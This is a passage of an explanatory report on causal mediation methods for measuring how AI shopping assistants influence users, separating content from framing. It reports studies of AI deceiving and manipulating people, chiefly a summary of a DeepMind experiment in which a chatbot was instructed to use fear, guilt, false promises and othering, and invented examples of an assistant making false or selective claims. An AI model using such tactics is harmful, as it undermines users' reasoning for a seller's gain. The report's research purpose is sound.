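In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and James Robins proposed effects that do not require each user's own value of the mediator. Let G(x) be a value drawn at random from the mediator's distribution in setting x, among users with the same characteristics before the conversation. The interventional direct and indirect effects are

IDE = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

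IIE = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

A lottery now decides who hears a warning. The researcher needs to know how often each assistant warns users, but not which users would hear a warning from both. With no prior characteristics to take into account, the data give every term:

E[Y(1, G(x))] = Σ E[Y | X=1, l, m] · P(l | X=1) · P(m | X=x)

This requires the warning to be as good as randomly assigned among users with the same setting, prior characteristics and message. It doesn't require the cross-world assumption or the absence of intermediate confounders.

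The neutral assistant warns 44% of all users, and the promoting one warns 70%. Among users of the promoting setting, assigning a warning to everyone rather than no one would raise picks from 22% to 52%. The IIE is therefore 0.26 × 30 = 7.8 points. For the owner, this is the change in sales to expect if the badge stayed in place and a lottery raised the frequency of warnings from 44% to 70%.

The IIE does not measure how much of the 19-point rise passed through warnings. At 7.8 points, it is below even the smallest natural indirect effect that fits the log, which is 9. The interventional direct effect is 8.8 points, so the two add up to 16.6 points rather than 19. The totals differ because each assistant gives its warnings mostly to users who ask about the rival, while a lottery would assign them regardless of whether users ask. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that anyone would carry out such a lottery,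 since doctors rarely treat patients this way. Software could do it easily, but an assistant that warned against books at random would be a different product from the one under study.

### An indirect effect that no individual has

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, objects that these effects can indicate mediation where there is none. In an invented example, M is now 1 if the advice contains an argument for the promoted book and 0 if it doesn't. For half of the users, the promoting setting changes M from 0 to 1, but these users ignore arguments and never pick the book. The other half pick the book whenever they see the argument, but they receive M = 0 in both settings.

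No user has an indirect effect, because the users who receive new content are not the ones who would respond to it. But the interventional calculation reassigns content among users at random. When M is drawn from the promoting setting's distribution, half of all users receive the argument, including half of those who would follow it, so 25% of users pick the book. When M is drawn from the neutral distribution, nobody picks the book. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points.

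Miles proposes two versions of a test for any measure of mediation. The sharp null criterion requires the measure to be zero if no person's outcome would change when their mediator is switched from its value in one setting to its value in the other. A weaker version, called the "sharper" null criterion, requires zero only when, for every person, either the setting does not affect the mediator or the mediator does not affect the outcome. The natural indirect effect meets both criteria, but the interventional indirect effect meets neither without added assumptions. In Miles's counterexamples, the interventional effect comes arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction when it should be zero.

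A measure should also have the right sign when content moves everyone in the same direction or not at all. The interventional effect can fail this requirement too. Suppose the promoting setting removes the argument for 50% of users, who would ignore it, and adds it for 20%, who follow it. The remaining 30% would follow it but never receive it. The natural indirect effect is +20 points. But the share of users who receive the argument falls by 30 points, and half of all users would follow it, so the interventional effect is −15 points. A regulator relying on this estimate would conclude that the content discouraged purchases, when it had only encouraged them.

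If we recorded beforehand which users follow arguments, we could run the lottery within each group, and the problem would disappear. We can't do this with an intermediate confounder, because the user's second message may reveal what kind of user is writing, but only after the setting has influenced it. Miles shows that running the lottery among users who sent the same message doesn't help either, because the spurious effect can then approach 50 points in either direction.

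VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated the objection in 2017. They argued that the people whose mediator changes and the people who respond to the mediator would be entirely different only in "extremely unusual settings". Complete separation is probably rare, but an assistant that adapts to its users could come closer to it than a drug does, for example if it argues longest with people who resist every argument and stops early with those who are easy to persuade. Partial separation is enough to distort the size of the effect and, as the last example shows, can reverse its sign.

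### What the interventional effect still measures

Miles argues for reading interventional effects as comparisons between two policies, and does not recommend discarding them. The paper's example is a study of whether, among HIV patients in Nigeria, one drug regimen led to more treatment failures than another because patients adhered to it less well. Side effects were a likely intermediate confounder, because the regimen can cause them and they can affect both adherence and the outcome. An analysis that ignored this confounder gave an estimated indirect effect of 0.14 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

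If that number were exactly right as an interventional effect, it would measure how the failure rate on one regimen would change if patients' adherence were drawn at random from one regimen's adherence pattern instead of the other's. Even then, according to Miles, it would not show that the drug affected any patient's outcome through adherence. Such comparisons can be useful to researchers on health disparities, for example, who want to know how much a gap between two groups would narrow if one group had the other's distribution of some resource, whether or not group membership caused the difference in resources.

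Even with an intermediate confounder, the interventional and natural indirect effects coincide if the setting does not change the mediator's average effect on the outcome. But the natural effect is then identifiable too, so the interventional one has no advantage. In *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, Chen and Lin (2025) make a similar comparison that includes separable effects, and conclude that the natural indirect effect is the most fundamental of the three. They are right if the question is about mechanism, but an answer about individual mechanisms could be less useful to an owner deciding how often the assistant should warn people.

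### Changing the information instead of the variable

Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, tries to keep the focus on mechanism while avoiding the recanting witness problem. The idea comes from audit studies, in which researchers send employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The researchers change only the information that reaches the employer, not anyone's race or gender.

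Díaz applies the same idea to the arrows in a causal diagram. To test a route, the analyst imagines replacing the information passed along an arrow with noise, here a random draw from the distribution of the exposure among similar people. In the bookshop, the program that writes the second reply would receive a randomly drawn setting, while the user still saw the real badge. If this weakens the relationship between the setting and the choice, the setting was influencing the choice through that route.

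With one intermediate confounder there are four routes, and Díaz proves that the measure for each route is zero when no mechanism operates along it. This property avoids the 25-point error. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends the approach to a wider class of interventions. It replaces some of the confounder's conflicting values with substitutes called "recanting twins", and reports a separate term that is zero when the variable is not an intermediate confounder. A large value for this term would indicate that the user's messages matter too much to ignore.

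These measures are harder to act on, however. Díaz describes them as descriptive rather than prescriptive, so they do not estimate what would happen under a policy that someone could adopt. This matters less for the assistant's side of a conversation, where an engineer can feed a random setting into one component. Nobody can do the same to the path from the setting to the user's next message, because that path runs through the user's mind.

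### Can a marker replace the second world?

The marker that Nabi and Benkeser propose, S, has to meet two conditions before it can stand in for a person's mediator in the reference setting. People without it never have the mediator in either setting, and people with it always have it in the reference setting. If the promoting setting mostly adds warnings, it has to serve as the reference here, so S marks the users whom the promoting assistant would warn. The quantity that combined two settings then becomes a weighted average, or mixture, of outcomes in the neutral setting alone:

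E[Y(0, M(1))] = E[Y(0, 1) | S=1] · P(S=1) + E[Y(0, 0) | S=0] · P(S=0)

Together, these strict conditions imply that the promoting setting never removes a warning the neutral setting would have given, and that S perfectly predicts the promoting assistant's warnings. Warnings from a language model that samples its words at random will rarely be that predictable.

In a two-turn conversation, the researcher would also need a marker for the user's message. This could show how much the two groups of askers overlap, and therefore whether the indirect effect in the bookshop is nearer 9 points or 21. But Nabi and Benkeser show that even with such a marker, the researcher must assume that the kind of message a person would write in each setting carries no further information about the warning or the choice. The proposal identifies the missing information but does not supply it. A company can run a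 second copy of its assistant to see what it would have written, but it cannot do the same with the user.

### When people use the assistant for weeks

Over several weeks, trust can be an intermediate confounder, just as the user's second message can. Good or bad advice in the first week changes how much a user trusts the assistant in the second. That trust then affects what the user asks, and therefore what the assistant advises. It also affects what the user chooses. Each further session can add another intermediate confounder.

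Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend comparing whole histories of exposure instead of tracing the routes of influence. They write mainly about doctors who make some decisions with an algorithm's recommendation and some without, but their four effects can also be used to compare a promoting assistant with a neutral one. Suppose that in week eight, a promoted book is picked by 40% of users who have always had the neutral assistant, 50% of those who get the promoting assistant for the first time that week, 44% of those who have always had the promoting assistant, and 36% of those who had it for seven weeks and have just returned to the neutral one.

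| Effect | Comparison in week eight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always promoting − always neutral | 44 − 40 = +4 points |
| Immediate | Promoting for the first time − always neutral | 50 − 40 = +10 points |
| Habituation | Always promoting − promoting for the first time | 44 − 50 = −6 points |
| Skilling | Promoting until last week − always neutral | 36 − 40 = −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Reporting only the 4-point total would hide that the promotion works well on newcomers but loses most of its effect as users gain experience. The skilling effect is named for the worry that doctors who rely on an algorithm will lose their own skills. In the bookshop, it would mean that users were still warier of promoted books after the promotion stopped.

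These effects need no cross-world assumption, because each compares histories a researcher can assign at random. But none of them separates content from delivery, and habituation covers every lasting change in the user, including trust. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. A simpler trial that keeps each person in one condition throughout can estimate the global effect more efficiently, but it cannot estimate the other three.

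Randomizing each decision separately is riskier. A doctor who has worked with the algorithm all morning may treat the next patient differently even when the recommendation is hidden, so the unassisted decisions no longer show how the doctor would decide without having used the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if people come to rely on the algorithm too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. A company that tests its chatbot by assigning a setting to each conversation rather than each user could make the same error. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance in the review, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behavior over repeated use.

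The formal results assume an algorithm that gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that many language models do not fit this description but argue that the same concepts apply. Updates to the model during a trial would make week eight differ from week one for reasons unrelated to the user. An assistant that remembers past conversations is even harder to evaluate, because the habituation effect then includes the assistant's adaptation to the user as well as the user's own adaptation.

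## Where does content end and framing begin?

In the examples so far, the mediator was a simple variable, such as whether the assistant gave a warning. Real conversations are long stretches of text, so researchers have to decide which parts count as content before they can estimate an effect through it. This decision can change the estimate as much as a hidden confounder can.

### When the transcript carries the whole effect

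Suppose the bookshop removes the badge, so that its two settings differ only in the hidden instructions that the model receives. Users see the same page in both settings and never see the instructions. Let M be the full transcript, meaning every word that the user and the assistant wrote, in order and with its formatting. Then for any transcript m,

Y(1, m) = Y(0, m)

The instructions can reach the user only through the conversation, so the same conversation must lead the same user to the same choice. That is, Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for any transcript m. Setting m to the neutral transcript M(0) gives Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0), so the natural direct effect is zero and the whole effect is indirect, whichever order we use. This result depends on what the design lets users see, not on a comparison between users, so it holds even if something like eagerness affects both the conversation and the choice.

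The two chat groups in the book-shopping experiment differed in this way. But the transcript includes the user's own messages, so the argument does not show that the whole effect comes from the assistant's words. It also holds only if nothing outside the transcript changes. If the hidden instructions slow the replies, users may notice the delay, which is part of delivery.

The equation no longer holds when a badge, a label or a new layout is added, because a user may choose differently after the same conversation with a badge beside it. The direct effect then measures delivery. Engineers can separate delivery from the text precisely because they know which part of the software writes the reply and which part draws the page, but they have no similar way to separate content from framing within the reply.

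### What a "direct" remainder measures

Whole transcripts almost never match each other, so researchers code each one into a few variables. Any effect that those variables miss is then counted as "direct", even when the true direct effect is zero.

In an invented example, the hidden instructions raise the share of conversations with a warning from 20% to 70%, and the share with enthusiastic praise for the promoted book from 10% to 90%. A warning adds 20 percentage points to the chance that a user picks the book, and praise adds 25. Both with and without the instructions, warnings and praise occur independently of each other and of the user's prior wishes. The total effect is 0.5 × 20 + 0.8 × 25 = 30 points.

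| What the researchers code | Indirect effect | "Direct" effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 10 points | 20 points |
| Praise only | 20 points | 10 points |
| Both | 30 points | 0 points |
| Warnings only, with one conversation in five miscoded | about 3 points | about 27 points |

The users and their choices are the same in every row. In the last row, the coder correctly labels 80% of the conversations with a warning and 80% of those without. These errors favour neither setting, but they still remove about two thirds of the estimated effect through warnings. They make the rise in warnings look like 30 points instead of 50, and they mix warned and unwarned users, which roughly halves the apparent effect of a warning. A study that uses a language model to code transcripts can therefore underestimate the effect of content because the model makes random mistakes.

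The full-transcript argument gives researchers a check. If only the hidden instructions differ, the estimated direct effect should approach zero as the coding improves. If the estimate stays large, either the coding still misses something or a confounder is distorting the estimate. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence that neither problem is present, because two errors can cancel.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, shows how much the meaning of "direct" depends on the choice of mediator. In one task, the treatment lowered document quality scores by 4.96 points. With word count as the mediator, the researchers attributed 1.61 of those points, or 32.6% (95% confidence interval 17.7% to 52.8%), to document length. The table labels the other 3.34 points "direct". If graders saw only the documents, those points also came through the text,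 through something other than its length. This "direct" effect would then be mostly an effect of content, which a study with content as the mediator would count as indirect.

Randomizing the chatbot's instructions does not solve the problem, because users also shape the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon steers the conversation towards civility, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. A randomized experiment of this kind identifies the effect of assigning people to the uncivil chatbot, but identifying the effect of incivility itself requires further assumptions.

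### Turning text into a variable

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) calls the rule that turns a text into a variable a codebook function, g. For a candidate's biography T, g(T) might be 1 if the text mentions military service and 0 otherwise. A person or an algorithm can apply the rule. Egami and colleagues stress that no single g is correct, because different questions need different summaries, but some summaries suit a given question better than others.

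They also describe the temptation to use a general label, which makes a finding more interesting but may describe the measure less faithfully. A program can count exclamation marks very well, but if a researcher labels the result "framing", readers will think they have learned about tone, emphasis and order too.

To treat a difference in responses as the effect of the coded feature, researchers need an assumption called sufficiency. Averaged over readers, two texts with the same code must produce the same response:

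E[Y(T)] = E[Y(T′)] whenever g(T) = g(T′)

Egami and colleagues show how easily this can fail. Two biographies may both say that a candidate served in the military, but only one adds that the candidate was dishonorably discharged. Both get the same code, but voters will react to them differently. Likewise, "this translation has a few errors" and "this translation is unreadable" are both warnings against a rival book.

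Every combination of features must also have some chance of occurring. If an assistant always praises the promoted book when it criticizes a rival, the company cannot separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the praise, however many conversations it records.

The last danger is that researchers develop the codebook on the same texts they use to estimate the effect. Text has so many possible features that a search will find some that seem to matter only by chance. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random, developing the codebook on one part, and using the other part once, only to estimate the effect. This prevents overfitting, but it doesn't clarify an ambiguous distinction between content and framing.

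### Claims and tone arrive together

Features of a text also tend to occur together. *TEXT-TRANSPORT* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) defines the "natural effect" of an attribute as the difference in average response between texts that have it and texts that lack it, with everything else left as it usually occurs. (This is a different concept from Pearl's natural effects.) For example, optimism tends to come with positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes part of the effect of positive emotion.

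In Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, the same researchers study the alternative. The isolated effect compares texts with and without the attribute while the rest of the text, R, follows the same distribution in both groups:

isolated effect = E[Y(1, R)] − E[Y(0, R)]

Suppose a false claim about a rival adds 5 points to picks of the promoted book, and an excited tone adds 20. The tone is excited in 80% of replies with a false claim and in 20% of the others. The isolated effect of a false claim is 5 points, but its natural effect is 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 17 points. A filter that deleted only the false sentences would lower picks by 5 points. If the company retrained the assistant and it became calmer as well as more truthful, the drop could be closer to 17 points.

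In their 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues preferred the natural effect because optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret. Their later paper gives a good reason to prefer the isolated effect. Someone who finds that inaccurate texts influence readers needs to know whether to act on the inaccuracies, the inflammatory language that accompanies them, or both. The isolated effect is more relevant to dividing content from framing.

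It is also harder to estimate, because the researcher has to summarize "the rest of the text" in numbers. A crude summary may miss the tone and leave its effect mixed with the claim's, while a detailed one may identify the texts that contain the claim so precisely that no comparable texts without it remain. In a test on Amazon reviews with partly artificial outcomes, Lin and colleagues came closer to the true effect as they adjusted for more categories of language, from two up to nine. The results were weaker in a test on real Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, which used a clinical trial as the true answer. Most summaries gave the right sign, but every confidence interval included zero. Both tests also assumed that the main feature was coded accurately, and the researchers leave errors in that coding to future work.

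The difficulty remains even when researchers generate new texts for a study. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, changed single features by intervening on a language model's internal activity while it wrote. They warn that such steering is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb related features. They therefore summarize each text numerically, remove the information about the target feature from the summary, and adjust for what is left. This markedly reduced estimation error in simulations. But if a tone always accompanied the target feature, the procedure would also remove the tone from the summary and count the tone's influence as part of the feature's effect.

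### Using the model's own representation

Researchers who generate a text can also record the numbers inside the model from which the text came. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use this internal representation to adjust for features that nobody has listed in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. An open-weight model writes the texts, or repeats existing ones word for word, and the researchers show them to randomly chosen readers.
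2. The researchers code the feature of interest and save the model's internal representation of each text. In their tests this was a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A neural network condenses the representation into a smaller summary that helps to predict readers' responses. Imai and Nakamura call this summary a "deconfounder".
4. The researchers estimate the feature's effect after adjusting for the summary.

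Adjusting for the full representation would not work, because it determines the text and therefore whether the feature is present. No text with the feature could be matched to a text without it that has the same representation. The network is therefore trained to predict only the response, so that its summary need not encode whether the feature is present.

Two assumptions matter most. The model must always produce the same text from the same internal state, which researchers can usually arrange by switching off random sampling. It must also be possible to change the feature without changing anything else in the text that affects the response.

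Imai and Nakamura applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. Mentioning military experience raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). On the same data, two older methods, which had to learn a representation from the finished texts, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points. The new estimate is much more believable, although only 362 of the 5,291 observations involved a biography with military experience. The wide spread of estimates also shows that the result can depend heavily on how a method adjusts for the biographies' other features.

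In simulations, the method worked well when the feature was separable. When the researchers defined the feature and the confounder by overlapping topics, every method, including their own, performed poorly. They suggest checking whether the summary predicts the feature almost perfectly, which is a sign of trouble. They also propose having a person or a model change only the feature, then repeating the experiment with the altered texts.

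Content can plausibly be separated from framing when the content is military service, since a biography can mention it in any tone. Separation is less plausible for a warning, which is hard to write without sounding negative. In live chat, researchers also can't fully randomize the prompts, as the method requires, because the user's own messages are part of the prompt. The method therefore suits fixed advice given to many people better than it suits dialogue.

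In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) search for the feature with the largest effect on the outcome instead of choosing one in advance. They consider only features that are neither too rare nor too common. In their main example, a university instructor wants a course description that attracts more students. The search might find that courses in one subject enrol more students than courses in another, but the instructor cannot change the subject of the course. Wibisono and Wang therefore have the user specify which part of the text must stay fixed, and search only the rest. For text, they often call the fixed part content and the rest style.

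In this method, the user sets the boundary between content and style according to what they can change. A regulator of AI advice would draw it elsewhere, because an assistant can change its claims as easily as its tone. The search could help a regulator find an influential feature that nobody had thought to code. It does not show how much of the total effect comes from content, because it looks for one strong feature rather than dividing the effect among all of them.

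### Four hard cases

One way to tell whether two replies differ in content or only in framing is to imagine a reader who believes every word of both. If both replies would leave that reader with the same beliefs about the books, they differ only in framing. Many cases are easy to classify this way, but some common sales techniques are not.

Suppose the promoted book and its rival are both abridged, but the assistant mentions this only about the rival. Users are likely to conclude that the promoted book is complete. This reply differs from an even-handed one in content, because one states a fact that the other leaves out. A coder who checks one sentence at a time will record an accurate claim. The coder has to compare the descriptions of the two books to notice that the reply misleads.

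The order of options within a reply is normally framing, and position on the page is delivery. But if the assistant writes "best match first", or if the user asked for a ranking, the order is content because it indicates which book is best. The same order can therefore be framing in one conversation and content in another, and a coder who sees only the list cannot tell which.

A stated confidence level, such as "There is a 90% chance you will enjoy this", is a claim that the shop could check by asking many users who received that estimate whether they enjoyed the book. One reader may take "You'll love this!" as a similar estimate, while another takes it as mere cheerfulness. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property a writer intends from the one a reader perceives, and shows that the two have the same effect if readers perceive the intention correctly. With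 a chatbot, it is unclear whose intention a coder should look for, so asking readers what they understood seems more reliable. However, Imai and Nakamura warn that readers' own characteristics may affect both what they perceive and how they respond.

If the assistant never mentions the book that would suit the user best, the omission also counts as content, because it changes the set of claims in the reply. A coder can detect it only by comparing the reply with the catalogue, or with what the neutral assistant writes in response to the same request. If the codebook lists only what is present, the omission's effect will end up in the direct remainder, where a careless reader could mistake it for framing.

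Such choices can determine the result. Suppose the enthusiastic praise in the 30-point example was always the phrase "the best thriller of the year". Content accounts for all 30 points if the coders class the phrase as a claim, but only 10 if they class it as enthusiasm. Researchers cannot tell from the data which classification is right, so they should publish their codebook and report the content share under both a narrow and a broad definition.

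### Is this the line between persuasion and manipulation?

False claims can be manipulative, so the line between content and framing cannot exactly match the line between honest persuasion and manipulation. The two lines might still be close on the influential view that manipulation is influence that bypasses rationality, because claims seem to affect people through their reasoning, while tone and emphasis seem to bypass it.

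Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that bypassing reason is both too broad and too narrow a criterion for manipulation. People often accept testimony at face value because they trust the source, which bypasses conscious deliberation but is unlikely to be manipulation. Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason. Klenk also doubts that wording alone can identify manipulation, since "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation.

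Other criteria have problems too. If manipulation has to be hidden, a subscription made deliberately tiring to cancel does not count, because its victims know what is happening. If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, an AI system that has no intentions may not count either. Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference, under which influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and its method is not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This fits the promoting assistant well, since its owner wants sales and may not care how the assistant gets them. But the criterion may be too strict, because a seller who gives accurate facts only to increase sales would also count as manipulative.

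None of these criteria matches the boundary between content and framing, and examples of all four combinations are easy to find:

| | Helps the user to reason | Undermines the user's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An accurate account of a rival book's flaws | A false claim that the rival is out of print |
| Framing | Headings that make a long comparison easier to follow | Alarmed wording that rushes the user into a choice |

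A finding that 90% of an effect passed through content would therefore not show that the influence was legitimate.

### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. Because misrepresentation is part of the content, their definition covers content as well as framing.

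The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. They also had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. About a third of the participants read one-sided arguments on flip cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their view. In half of these conversations, the model was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other half, it had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive.

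A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning". It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the version that was not. Yet on policy topics the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that participants already leaned towards, but not at reversing beliefs or getting people to commit money. In health, it reversed more beliefs than the other version.

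The two AI versions differed only in their hidden instructions, so by the full-transcript argument, any difference in outcomes must have passed through the conversation. The small differences in policy could mean that the cues had little effect, or that some worked while others backfired. The correlations fit the second explanation. Participants were more likely to move towards the model's view when it raised doubts about their surroundings or maligned other groups, and less likely when it appealed to fear or guilt. But the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, which would produce a negative correlation even if guilt had no effect. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

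The comparison with flip cards is harder to interpret because it changes the words, the layout and the chance to reply at once. The cards also had different supposed sources. In health, where they were presented as reviews from focus groups, the cards were unusually effective. The AI without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen beliefs there. The researchers suggest that how they introduced the cards may partly explain this.

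The cue counts don't measure framing either, because a false promise is a claim and an appeal to fear may rest on an accurate claim. Because of the instruction against deception, the two AI versions may also have differed in how many false claims they made. The study provides better evidence that frequent manipulation differs from successful manipulation than it does about which parts of a message persuade.

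Akbulut and colleagues count a manipulative attempt as a harm in itself, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. But mediation analysis can measure only influence that succeeded, so an appeal to guilt that changes nobody's choice adds nothing to either the content share or the framing share.

### Coding content for accuracy

The split is best defended as a first step. Once researchers have estimated the effect through content, they can code the claims for accuracy and divide that effect again. In the 30-point example, 10 points passed through warnings. If 6 of those came from false warnings and 4 from true ones, a regulator would know that a ban on false claims could remove about 6 points, provided the assistant did not replace those claims with something else. The regulator could not make that forecast from a single content share. The finer categories would also help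 a designer write a training objective that excludes some routes of influence but keeps the effect of true information.

Accuracy is also often easier to code than framing, because a fact-checker can compare a warning with the book. But fact-checking covers only what the assistant stated. The caveat about the abridged rival would pass, and so would a reply that left out the most suitable book. Coders need a separate category for replies that are true but selective, and to apply it they must know what an even-handed reply would have included. Each new category also makes some combinations of features rarer and gives coders another chance to make mistakes. As with the miscoded warnings, even random mistakes can make a real effect of content look like an effect of something else.

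## Can an experiment vary content and delivery separately?

The methods described so far try to separate the effects of a setting after it has changed several things at once. The bookshop's owner can instead switch on the badge or the assistant's instructions alone, since different parts of the software control them, and count how many users pick the promoted book.

### Splitting the setting into components

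In 2010, James Robins and Thomas Richardson used this idea to define direct and indirect effects. Robins and colleagues explain it with nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose a trial has shown that quitting smoking prevents heart attacks, partly by preventing high blood pressure. Nicotine-free cigarettes will soon go on sale, and health officials want to know how many heart attacks there would be if every smoker switched to them. Suppose also that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in smoke do not affect blood pressure. People who switched would have the blood pressure of non-smokers but would still inhale the other toxins. Their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)), the in-between outcome that defines the natural direct effect.

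Pearl had used a similar story, about a drug and aspirin, to argue that the natural direct effect matters in practice. Robins and colleagues observe that such stories never involve setting anyone's mediator. In the smoking example, the manufacturer changes the cigarette without anyone adjusting the smokers' blood pressure. They therefore define the effects in terms of the treatment's components, which always occur together today but could occur separately.

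In the bookshop, let *b* be 1 if the page carries the badge, and let *a* be 1 if the assistant has the promoting instructions. The separable effects are

separable direct effect = E[Y(b=1, a=0)] − E[Y(b=0, a=0)]

separable indirect effect = E[Y(b=1, a=1)] − E[Y(b=1, a=0)]

Each term is the average choice in one arm of a trial that assigns the badge and the instructions independently at random. Randomization is enough to estimate both effects, so the researcher does not need the cross-world assumption, a list of every common cause of the reply and the choice, or even a record of the replies.

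Calling these effects "direct" and "indirect" requires two further conditions, known as isolation. The badge must not affect what the assistant writes, and the instructions must affect the choice only through what the assistant writes. If both conditions hold for every user, the separable direct effect equals the natural direct effect. The separable indirect effect then equals the total indirect effect, because the instructions are added with the badge already in place.

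According to Chen and Lin, isolation must hold for every user, not just on average. The badge might lead the assistant to warn some users more and others less, leaving the overall frequency of warnings unchanged. The separable indirect effect could then differ from zero even if no change in the warnings altered any user's choice. Chen and Lin add that experiments can test whether the conditions hold on average but not whether they hold for each user. This objection is serious for a drug, but in software an engineer can check that the program that writes the reply never receives the badge's status, which establishes the first condition for every user.

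The four-arm trial also tests the mediation formula. In the invented case of the eager users, the formula predicts that 30.5% of users would pick the book if they saw the badge with the neutral assistant's replies. A trial with that arm would find 40%, the same as in the other three arms, which would show that at least one of the formula's assumptions was wrong. Andrews and Didelez point out more generally that a hidden common cause prevents researchers from learning separable effects only when the components always vary together in the data.

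A setting may also contain parts nobody has listed. Robins and colleagues mention a six-arm trial that adds the two original treatments to the four assembled ones. If the shop's usual promoting setting sold more copies than the badge and the instructions together, the owner would know to look for a third component, such as a different default option.

*Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) considers separable effects to be directly relevant to drug development because they describe modified treatments that a company might make. They are relevant to software for the same reason, and a software company can make the modified version in an afternoon.

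### The placebo trial as a model

The placebo-controlled trial is the most familiar experiment of this kind. Taking a medicine involves both a chemical and everything around it, including the patient's expectation of getting better. A placebo supplies the expectation without the chemical, so the difference in outcomes between the drug and placebo groups is the effect of the chemical on people who expect to benefit.

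An ordinary placebo trial has only two of the four possible arms. Researchers could measure the effect of expectation alone by adding an untreated group, and the effect of the chemical alone by also adding a group that receives the drug without knowing it. Suppose 30% of untreated patients recover, 45% of those on the placebo, 42% of those who receive the drug secretly, and 65% of those who receive it knowing they are in a trial. The chemical adds 20 points with expectation and 12 without it, just as the warnings in the bookshop added more when the badge was present.

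The trial can fail if the drug has noticeable side effects. Patients with a dry mouth may guess that they have the real drug and expect more from it. The chemical then affects expectation, so isolation no longer holds. The comparison still gives the effect of receiving the drug instead of the placebo, but part of that effect now comes from expectation. For this reason, some researchers use a placebo that causes similar side effects.

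Experiments on AI advice can fail in a similar way. A researcher may label a chatbot's text "written by a human expert", but readers who recognize the chatbot's style will not believe it.

### Two replies to one prompt

When the mediator is a chatbot's first reply, the software can produce the versions for both settings before the user sees either. The natural effects have long seemed impossible to measure by experiment because a mediator such as a person's blood pressure can be observed only in the setting that person has lived through. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, write that no study design can guarantee the assumptions behind these effects, citing Robins and Greenland's 1992 paper among others.

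The experiment could work as follows:

1. The user types a request on a page that looks the same for everyone.
2. The shop sends the request to the neutral and the promoting assistant and stores both replies.
3. One coin toss selects the reply, and another decides whether to show the badge.
4. After the same delay in every arm, the page shows the selected reply with or without the badge, and the user chooses a book.

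In the original bookshop example, where the promoting setting changed only the badge and the warnings, the four arms would show these shares of users picking the promoted book:

| | Neutral assistant's reply | Promoting assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| No badge | 23% | 32% |
| Badge | 37% | 58% |

The arm with the badge and the neutral reply gives E[Y(1, M(0))] directly. Subtracting the arms' average outcomes gives the natural direct and indirect effects, again 14 and 9 points, as well as the total direct and indirect effects and the 12-point interaction.

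These answers do not depend on the assumptions that caused problems earlier. In the version of the shop where blunt users distrusted warnings beside a badge, the mediation formula gave a natural direct effect of 14 points instead of 10. In the new arm, 33% of users would pick the book, which gives the correct 10 points even if nobody had considered bluntness. Each user receives a reply to their own prompt, which preserves any link between the prompt and the choice.

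Robins and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical study with a similar structure. People in a poor area can buy ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, from local shops. Those in a randomized trial of the drug also have access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. The in-between outcome is what would happen if people decided for themselves whether to take the drug, as they do outside the trial, but had access to the clinic. An organization could arrange this, but it would have to announce the clinic only after people had decided, because knowing about it might affect their decision. For the same reason, the bookshop has to hide the badge until the user has sent the prompt.

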